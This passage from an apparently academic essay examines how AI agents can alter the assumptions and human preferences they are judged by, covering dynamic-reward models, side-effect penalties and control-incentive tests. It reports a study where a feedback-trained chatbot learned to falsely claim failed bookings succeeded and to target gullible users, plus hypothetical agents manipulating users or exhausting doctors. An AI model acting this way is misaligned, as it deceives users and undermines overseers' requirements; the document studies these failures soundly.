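Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so that kβ is 0.5. Inflation has averaged 2% for many years, so everybody expects 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to data from such years will find that output above trend equals half the inflation rate, minus one percentage point, and will predict that steady inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend. The government adopts the policy. Once suppliers expect 6%, there is no surprise, and output returns to trend. If the policy also makes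 inflation more erratic, so that σ² triples, k falls from a half to a quarter, and a surprise of the same size has half its former effect.

The curve described the economy accurately as long as nobody relied on it to set policy. It could have passed every test on past data.

The errors could also be large in other cases. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that invest. A temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest sooner, but economists had calculated its effect as if firms expected it to be permanent. With Lucas's figures for the cost of capital and for wear, a frequent but short-lived credit would have about seven times the effect they calculated. A credit that is available for about one year after five years without it would have about 4.5 times the calculated effect.

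Lucas observed that when economists' forecasts had been too high for some time, they lowered a constant in the equation and kept using it. Such adjustments work well for short-term forecasts, much as retraining works for the hospital program, but they do not make the equations better at predicting the effects of a new policy. Similarly, for someone monitoring an AI system, accurate day-to-day predictions are weak evidence that the assumptions would still hold if the system behaved differently.

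### The search for something deeper

Lucas and others hoped that economists could find relations underlying the estimated equations that would still hold after a change of policy. If people's preferences and the available technology stay the same, an economist can use them to work out what people will do under the new policy. In the Phillips curve model, kβ changes with policy, but β might not. Lucas reasoned that β depends on how well goods keep in storage and on how willing people are to work more today so that they can work less tomorrow. He expected it to be reasonably stable over time and similar in economies at a similar level of development.

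Lucas expected this but did not demonstrate it. He acknowledged in a footnote that technological change can shift the relations between what firms use and what they produce. He also noted that tests kept finding anomalies in one of the most successful theories of this kind, which holds that people's spending follows their long-run income. An AI agent could disturb such parameters more directly than a central bank can. For example, an agent that reorganised the storage of goods would change one of the things β depends on.

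Predictions of how people respond to machine learning models have similar problems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a common approach, which assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, knows the model and changes their details whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. This implies sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't match what people do. If even a small fraction of people do not act strategically, the stable points that the theory predicts can disappear. Decision rules that are optimal under this assumption also burden the people they judge more than rules based on a broad class of alternative assumptions. Assumptions about individual choice are not automatically more reliable than the patterns they are supposed to explain.

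An imperfect model of how people respond to a system can still be useful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result that divides the extra risk from using such a model into two parts. One part comes from having too few observations and shrinks as data accumulate. The other comes from having the wrong kind of model and remains however much data is collected. Methods that assume less about people's reactions avoid this permanent error but learn much more slowly, so a roughly correct model can give better results when data are scarce.

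### Can the machine falsify the response model?

A response model is itself an indicative statement. Perdomo and colleagues state that their map D stays fixed, so a given model produces the same distribution of data whenever people deploy it. But a machine whose behaviour can change the doctor's attention may also be able to change how that attention responds to the machine.

Suppose the polyp detector marks every faintly suspicious spot for a month and then goes back to marking cautiously. The response model predicts that the doctor will again find 50% of the unmarked polyps, but the doctor has learned to disregard the screen and now finds 35%. The engineers can add the machine's past behaviour to the model, and some researchers have extended performative prediction in this way. But the machine might also change how quickly doctors recover from such a month, perhaps by influencing their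 training, and the engineers would then have to model that too.

Haavelmo saw the same difficulty and wrote that autonomy is highly relative, because any system of relations might follow from a more basic system that would survive more changes. Critics later applied the point to Lucas. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas and Thomas Sargent's method of evaluating policy was open to Lucas's own critique. One reason is that people who expect the government to change its policy from time to time already act on that expectation under the old policy. Grossman proposes modelling how governments choose their policies. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a model of how the agent chooses its actions, which its designers often lack.

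In principle, the regress ends with a response model that specifies what the environment will do after every possible history, which Aminof and colleagues call an environment strategy. No action of the agent can make this model false, because it already covers every action. But engineers would have to be right about a vast number of histories that have never occurred, and they can observe only one history per hospital. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI, which would prove an agent's plans safe relative to a model of the world, depend on how much of such a response model engineers can get right.

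An agent that uses a response model to choose its actions will also tend to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose engineers estimate the results of a hundred ways of marking the screen, and some estimates are too high while others are too low. The highest estimate is more likely than most to be too high. This happens even if the agent has no intention of exploiting the errors, and it gets worse as the agent has more behaviours to choose from. Experiments are needed to find out whether learning agents actually exploit shifts of this kind.

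Engineers can make the claim easier to keep true by weakening it. In performative prediction, the sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move without specifying where they will move. Suppose the polyp detector has ten sensitivity settings, and a trial at the third finds that the doctor and the tool together detect 94% of the polyps in view. If moving by one setting changes the total by at most one percentage point, every setting up to the seventh meets the requirement of 90%. The engineers could let the agent choose among these settings and require a new trial before it used the eighth. The one-point limit could still be wrong, for instance if doctors suddenly lose patience at the sixth setting, but it holds for many more kinds of doctor than an exact prediction for each setting would.

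## When the system changes what people want

A response model lets engineers judge each behaviour by its result, because the requirement stays the same while the facts change. The doctor in the polyp example may become less attentive, but the hospital still wants 90% of the polyps found. If the machine can also change what the hospital wants, engineers no longer have a fixed requirement to judge its behaviour against.

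Customers' wants strain Jackson's separation of domain facts from requirements more than any other fact about the environment. A customer's want is a fact about a person, so it belongs in E, the domain facts, as the doctor's eyesight does. It is also the source of R, the requirements, because the customer decides what is worth having. A machine that changes the want changes both E and R, so it can succeed by changing the requirements instead of meeting the original ones.

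*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she goes back to unhealthy food and is sincerely content. The assistant has failed if R was "Alice eats healthily" but succeeded if R was "Alice gets the food she wants", although the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

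Engineers can keep wants out of R for a lift, but a general assistant has to serve people whose aims its designers can't list in advance. A customer who wrote the first version of R may also change it after talking to the assistant.

### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases with a model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent picks an action in each state, the action leads with some probability to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total score.

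A DR-MDP replaces the fixed reward function with a family of them. It has five elements, whose letters follow the custom of this field and do not stand for the specification and the requirement:

- **S** is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- **Θ** is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects the person's judgement of what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
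- **A** is the set of actions open to the AI.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)** is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)** is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. There is one such function for every θ.

The person can use R_θ to score steps that happen while they are in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober person can have a view about what a barman should do when that person is drunk.

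In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two possible Bobs score the actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob** | 10 | −100 |
| **Influenced Bob** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI's score at each step comes from Bob as he is at the start of that step. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because natural Bob is still the judge. Every later one earns 100 from influenced Bob. The totals depend on the horizon, which is the number of steps the AI plans for:

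| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The system can choose this policy just by adding up his scores, without any hostility towards him.

### Two Bobs who cannot both be satisfied

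Natural Bob never wants the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, whereas influenced Bob always wants it to, even if he has recovered. No policy is therefore best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal for every reward function the person could come to have.

The scores alone don't justify siding with natural Bob, as most readers will. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second story that uses the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while she is tired. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, including at times when she is tired. Here, many people would side with the influenced person. A rule based only on the scores would have to treat Bob and Diana alike, either influencing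 both or leaving both alone.

Engineers could treat the person's wants as part of the environment and use a response model to predict exactly how each action will change them. They would then know which Bob each policy produces, but they would still have to make the difficult decision about which Bob's scores to use. Carroll and colleagues prove that once engineers have made that decision, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward function.

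### Current wants and initial wants

A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is roughly judging each step by what the person wants at that step. This rewards influence whenever people can become easier to please, even though it seems respectful to let the person living through a moment score it. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a person with two possible cognitive states who cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, influence is optimal for a long enough horizon.

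A stronger initial objection only delays this. If natural Bob scored his first conspiracy theory at −1,000 instead of −100, influence would become optimal at 13 steps instead of 3.

Someone who favors Bob's current wants might object that his scores are wrong. If he dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores too, and both would keep raising them forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 from the other, which philosophers dispute.

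Judging every step by the person's initial wants protects natural Bob, because the system then does nothing. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered by chance, the system would draw him back in. Relearning his wants from time to time might not free him, because influenced Bob would ask to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

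A system that acts on a person's initial wants can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps urging him on because his earlier self would have approved.

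### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose scores count:

| Objective | Which wants judge the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wants at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's wants at the end | Influences Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person's wants at the start | Locks wants in, and makes the poet miserable |
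| Natural shifts reward | The wants the person would have had at each step without the system | Still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current wants, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current wants, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants that the designers select | Designers have to know which set is right |
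| ParetoUD | All the wants the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The final-reward objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them can therefore earn a higher rating than a good one.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every reward function the person could have must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy can improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another. Only inaction passes in Bob's and Diana's cases. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes this test, so a real system would probably spend much of its time doing nothing.

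When ParetoUD does permit influence, the result can be strange. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he then drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because Charlie would score drinking two units higher than drinking one under any of his possible preferences. But once anxious, he scores his day at −5, down from −1 before the assistant intervened.

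Some researchers have suggested shortening the planning horizon instead. A system that plans for only two steps has no reason to influence natural Bob, and some kinds of influence take too many steps for such a system to discover. But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. A sensational headline may win a click today but make the reader trust the site less tomorrow, and a system that looks one step ahead counts only the click. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The right horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence, and a widely used system may be capable of several kinds at once.

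### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

These examples show which strategies an objective rewards, but a learning system might never find them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether one would in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

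Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the booking tool returned an error, and users tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. The false claim earns a better rating by hiding the error, and only talking the user out of the trip changes what the user wants.

The task about risky decisions is closer to Bob's case. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, since it assumes that the harmful choice is always pleasant.

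They also made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by letting only some users reward bad advice. Background notes hinted at which users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behavior. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

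Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop this. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but it sometimes led the trained model to manipulate users more subtly. Programs played all the users, so the experiments show what such training can teach a model, but not how easily a real person's wants would change.

### How people respond to persuasion and advice

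Trials show that a single conversation with AI can change people's attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI systems moved them 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. Participants gave the second rating straight after the conversation, so that rating cannot show how long the change lasts.

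The AI changed people's behavior as well as their stated opinions. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a children's charity.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller experiment, found that the effect did not fade over two weeks. About 50 people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgements. An index of movement in the intended direction was 0.087 straight after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later, compared with −0.020 and 0.030 for a neutral chatbot. The difference at two weeks was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers, so the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

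Attitudes may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that got people to act. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst way to get them to sign a petition.

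While these trials tested deliberate persuasion by AI systems, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied ordinary advice. Over five days, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model had access to earlier conversations in one group, a summary of a long questionnaire about the user in another, and no personal information in a third.

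Personalisation had little effect. It did not make people feel closer to the model, accept impossible suggestions from it more often or report disclosing more about themselves. On some measures it had the opposite effect. People with a personalised model were less likely than the third group to say afterwards that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

The larger changes came with repeated use, in all three groups. People felt closer to the model each day, and by the end they were more likely to agree that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. People whose model had a memory, and those whose model had no personal information, became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the questionnaire group did not. These changes in what people think a chatbot is for could affect what they later ask of one. But the study lasted five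 days, and because every participant used a chatbot, it cannot separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions twice.

Even if such changes faded quickly, a system could still gain from causing them. Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, but influencing him is still the best policy over three or more steps. A system that talks to someone every day can renew its influence every day. None of these trials tested a system that learned from people's changed preferences and kept adjusting to them, so the size of that effect is unknown.

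### Holding people to an earlier choice

One way to keep the requirement from changing is to fix it at one point in time, as customers do when they sign a requirements document. The machine must then satisfy the recorded wants, and changing the customer's mind does not directly help it do so. This is probably good enough for a short project with a clear purpose.

People also change their minds for good reasons. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when a user reverses a decision during a long conversation. In one scenario, a simulated executive who had dismissed an employee discussed the decision with a language model for ten rounds, then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the requested text in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, all five models Yang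 tested wrote what the user asked for every time.

Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people and a scripted assistant. Participants managed an imaginary investment, wrote a letter supporting it with the assistant, and later asked for a letter cancelling it. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and did not mention the difference. Of these, 45 (75%) sent it. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted a suspension, and the other 11 said they still wanted to cancel. They were no more likely to feel that the assistant had tried to change their mind than people who had received the letter they asked for.

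The 34 may have changed their minds because of the letter, or accepted it because they were already undecided. Even among people who received the correct letter, 43% ended up preferring a suspension. So an assistant that holds people to what they wanted earlier can change what they want now, much as the poet's assistant does.

People sometimes ask an assistant to refuse their own later requests. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. The programmer later asked for complete code and was delighted when the assistant refused. Alice, too, told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Yang would let the assistant enforce such a rule because the user authorised it. But this does not settle what the assistant should do if Alice withdraws the authorisation, since she had earlier asked it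 to ignore such a change of mind.

Another reference point is what the person would want now if the system had never existed. This allows for people growing up and changing their minds, but nobody can observe it. Researchers could compare users with non-users while a system is new. Once nearly everybody uses it, or hears about the world from people who do, there may be no suitable comparison group left.

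Engineers also have to decide whose preferences to record. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging people's preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Learning each person's preferences avoids this, but it also gives the system a detailed record of what pleases each person. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of lock-in and manipulation and thinks common safety limits can manage them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a society's values also drift as generations and conditions change. A record of everyone's preferences therefore goes out of date too.

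### Change that people would endorse

Few people object to every change in what they want. Teachers and therapists try to cause such changes, and their pupils and patients are often grateful. So perhaps it is acceptable for a system to change what people want, as long as they would endorse the change on reflection.

Many people would presumably welcome some changes, such as becoming more willing to admit that they might be wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a study of 400 people in which a reflective conversation led by AI made participants more intellectually humble. The effect was moderate in size and just as large two weeks later.

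But the influence may have shaped the person who endorses it. Bob endorses his conversion after he has been influenced, and the contented Alice endorses her diet. If later approval is enough, a system can justify any change that also alters the standards people use to judge it. This is why a system that optimizes the final-reward objective influences Bob even when the horizon is a single step.

Philosophers have tried to avoid this by asking what people would want under ideal conditions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using the wants people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Roderick Firth's ideal observer is omniscient. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state and report what they want, and that no known technique can infer a person's ideal wants from their actual, biased answers. Designers would have to guess, and their guess would be the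 privileged set of wants in the table.

### Limits on how wants may change

Kanwal and Tran propose governing the process by which wants change, instead of choosing one set of wants to serve. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable. Under their approach, which they call Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it does not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
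- **Reflective endorsement:** the person does not reject the course of events when looking back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it does not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it does not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it keeps the person's options open.

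An epistemic integrity constraint can make a distinction between Bob and Diana that the scores alone could not, because it considers whether beliefs are true. Conspiracy theories would generally make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas Diana's trainer can nudge her without telling her anything false. The constraint would not stop a system from changing what people want by showing them a one-sided selection of true facts.

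Bounded influence has the most precise definition. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy for comparison. The influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

E[…] is again an average, θₜ is the person's preference state at time t, and d measures the distance between the two averages. The constraint limits both Δ(t) at each step and its sum over all steps.

Suppose a person's support for some policy would stay at 50 out of 100 without the assistant. If the assistant raises it to 52 for ten weeks, the weekly influence is 2 and the total is 20. Raising it to 70 for one week also gives a total of 20, but would exceed a weekly limit of 5. The formula can miss some influence entirely because it compares averages. If an assistant were equally likely to push the person up to 70 or down to 30, the average would stay at 50 and the measured influence would be zero.

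Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a starting point and concede that the details require further moral choices. Reflective endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end, so the influenced Bob would pass it. Bounded influence depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no intervention, the constraint protects people from manipulation, but it may also stop a system from helping someone out of an addiction. For a pupil, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline, which would permit much more change.

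Somebody has to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits. In an ordinary project, the customer makes these choices along with the rest of R. But if the system is already in use, the customer may make them after months of talking to it.

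## Obliging the agent to leave its assumptions intact

To avoid leaving these choices to a customer already under the agent's influence, engineers can write a duty into S before the agent starts work. E3, the assumption that the doctor finds at least half of the polyps that the tool misses, would then be an instruction to the agent as well as a fact about the doctor. In Jackson's terms, the engineers give an indicative statement an optative counterpart. They have to word it carefully, because "leave E intact" could mean any of three duties:

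- **Maintain E.** The agent has to make E true, whatever threatens it.
- **Do not break E.** The agent must not cause E to fail, but it need not stop anything else from doing so.
- **Do not profit from changing E.** The agent may affect E, but whatever it achieves by way of a change in E does not count towards its goal.

Suppose an agent chooses how the polyp detector marks the screen and can also send messages to hospital staff. The duties permit different conduct:

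| What the agent does | Maintain E3 | Do not break E3 | Do not profit from changing E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands by while overwork makes the doctor careless | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Marks every faint suspicion to cover more polyps, and tires the doctor as a by-product | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Adds needless alarms because it scores better when the doctor is tired | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
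| Reports every lapse to the head of department, because it scores better when the doctor is alert | Allowed, and perhaps required | Allowed | Forbidden |

The duty not to profit in the last row applies even though the hospital wants alert doctors. An agent that earns credit for making doctors alert has a reason to manage them, and the duty removes that reason whether managing them would do good or harm.

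### Requiring both E and R

Requiring the agent to maintain the assumption E changes the specification from "if E then R" to "E and R". A controller can no longer satisfy it by making E false, so the controller that never grants a request and the robot that parks in the obstacle's corner both fail.

Usually, though, no controller can guarantee "E and R", so a synthesis tool would report that the specification is unrealizable. Engineers write an assumption because the machine cannot make the condition true by itself, as with the patrol robot and its door.

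A learning agent would instead do whatever made E more likely, which gives it a reason to control people so that they stay predictable. The agent with the polyp detector might report every lapse. A taxi-driving agent told to keep true the assumption that people rarely step into the road could meet its specification by braking late to frighten people back onto the kerb.

An example from Bloem and colleagues shows a further problem. A flight control system has to work on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If it had to keep that assumption true, it would have a reason to turn away the hundredth plane, even if that plane was nearly out of fuel. If the plane came anyway, "E and R" would be permanently false, and the system would gain nothing by serving the others. Bloem and colleagues use the example to argue against the ordinary implication, and they want a system that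 keeps serving planes as well as it can.

A defender of this duty could restrict it to conditions that a machine can properly maintain. For example, a lift controller can rest an overheating motor, and a polyp detector can warn the doctor that the lens is dirty. Bloem and colleagues recommend that a system "allow or help" its environment to fulfil the assumptions where possible. Helping is unobjectionable when the assumptions concern motors or lenses, but when they concern people's habits, it may be safer for the system only to allow people to fulfil them.

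### What counts as breaking an assumption

Under the duty not to break E, the agent has no obligation when E fails for other reasons. The duty resembles the requirement on assumption-preserving controllers, but those controllers come with a model that shows what each action rules out, whereas in a hospital somebody has to work out whether the agent caused E to fail.

Suppose a doctor finds 60% of unmarked polyps before the agent is introduced. A heavier workload alone would lower this to 53%, and the agent's marking alone would lower it to 54%. Together they lower it to 47%, so E3 fails. E3 would have held without the agent, which suggests that the agent broke it, but E3 would also have held without the extra work. Now suppose the workload alone would have lowered the figure to 48%. E3 would then have failed without the agent, so by the same test the agent didn't break it, even if its marking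 lowers the figure by another six points.

Engineers can avoid this by measuring how much the agent changes the doctor's performance, instead of asking whether it caused the failure. They still need a baseline estimate of how the doctor would have performed otherwise.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial shows how hard it is to find a baseline. Between November 2021 and June 2025, Pedersen and colleagues ran the periods before, with and after the tool in the same order for every doctor. So anything else that changed over those years could affect the comparison. For example, among the experienced doctors' patients, the share who came because of symptoms rose from 61.2% in the first period to 68.0% in the last.

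The average for experienced doctors stayed steady, but individual doctors' detection rates changed. One doctor's rate was 36.1% before the tool was introduced and 28.5% after it was removed. Another's went from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second figure comes from only 47 examinations. A duty to protect the average would not cover the first doctor's decline, which may or may not be chance, while protecting each doctor would require far more examinations than most doctors perform in a few months.

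### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have tried to build a duty of this kind into the reward itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A moderate β can stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps while still letting it break eggs for an omelette, because making the omelette earns a large reward.

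Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid worlds:

- **The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction** is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction** is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a certain square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state. When agents were penalised for deviations from that state, they took the dish off the belt under two of the three measures of deviation. Similarly, a hospital agent penalised for any change in junior doctors since their first day might stop them from improving.

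In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. In medicine, a penalty like this would keep accumulating for as long as a patient lived after the agent helped cure their disease.

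The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it. The method also compares how the two worlds would develop if the agent did nothing from then on, which catches delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt.

The deviation measure, d, also affects what the agent does. If d records only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all possible states. In a grid world where the agent had to push a box aside, relative reachability led the agent to leave the box where it could still be moved, while the simpler measure let the agent push it into a corner.

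Krakovna and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the stepwise baseline. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The baseline therefore always includes a crash, and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Similarly, once a doctor depends on the polyp detector's marks, the doctor will miss polyps if it stops marking, so the agent can cause the same misses in other ways without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that one is hard to define for all tasks. Engineers may be able to define one for a single task. For the polyp detector, cautious marking is an obvious choice.

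### A test for incentives to control

The duty not to profit from changing E concerns how the agent earns its reward, so it requires a different test. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) bases one on causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, one point represents the agent's decision, one or more represent its utility (the quantity it maximises), and the others represent features of the world. Arrows run from causes to effects.

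To test whether the agent has an incentive to control a feature X, we first find the agent's best decision and the utility it expects. We then keep that decision for everything except X, and give X the value it would have had under some other decision, d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as under d] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the utility. Here, "allows" means that some choice of numbers would create the incentive, though the real numbers may not.

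An invented case shows the calculation. A hospital rewards the agent for what the tool contributes: the share of polyps that the doctor finds on days with the tool, minus the share found on days without it. Let C be the share of polyps that the tool marks. Let A be the share that the doctor finds without a mark, and assume that it is the same on both kinds of day. The doctor finds C + (1 − C)A with the tool and A without it, so the difference simplifies to

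reward = C × (1 − A)

This is the share of polyps that the tool marks and the doctor would have missed. The diagram has two paths:

- marking style → C → reward
- marking style → A → reward

The agent can choose between three styles:

| Marking style | C | A | Polyps found with the tool | Reward | Reward with A held at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 50% | 90% | 40 | 40 |
| Cautious, with needless alarms | 80% | 10% | 82% | 72 | 40 |
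| Every faint suspicion | 90% | 25% | 92.5% | 67.5 | 45 |

The agent chooses to raise needless alarms, which exhaust the doctor and make the tool look indispensable. The doctor now finds only 82% of polyps, so R fails. If we keep this decision but set A to 50%, its value under cautious marking, the reward drops from 72 to 40. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the doctor's attention. It also has an incentive to control C, which the hospital wants.

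A side-effect penalty could prevent this. Suppose the agent loses β points for each percentage point A falls below 50%. If β is 1, the three styles earn 40, 32 and 42.5, so the agent marks every faint suspicion. If β is 2, they earn 40, −8 and 17.5, so it marks cautiously. The engineers have to choose the right β, and they can't work it out from the penalty alone.

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the objective instead. In their example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing users' opinions. If it is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences, changing their opinions does not increase its reward. The separate model must not have learned from opinions the system had already changed. Carroll and colleagues showed that relying on users' original preferences can lock people into preferences they would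 otherwise outgrow.

### Leaving out value gained through the doctor

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this redesign into a general method. They call a part of the world delicate if designers find it hard to say what it should be like and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. One example is a person's political beliefs. Another is the market price of an asset, because the law may forbid deliberately influencing it.

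The designers choose a default action, ā, and work out what value the delicate variable, Z, would have after it. They then score each action a by

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

The score is the average utility if the agent takes action a but Z behaves as it would have after the default action ā, so it leaves out any value that reaches the agent through Z. The last column of the polyp table shows this score with the doctor's attention as Z and cautious marking as ā. Needless alarms lose their advantage because they mark no additional polyps.

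The agent now marks every faint suspicion. R still holds, but E3 is false, and on days without the tool the doctor finds 25% of polyps instead of 50%. The agent has gained nothing from this change, so it has met its obligation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. Doctors' attention seems less stable. Engineers who want to protect it would have to add a penalty or forbid some styles of marking.

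The agent still responds to changes it did not plan. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream that will melt if the agent goes the long way. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10, but only if the person is in the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

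Designers can set the default in three ways:

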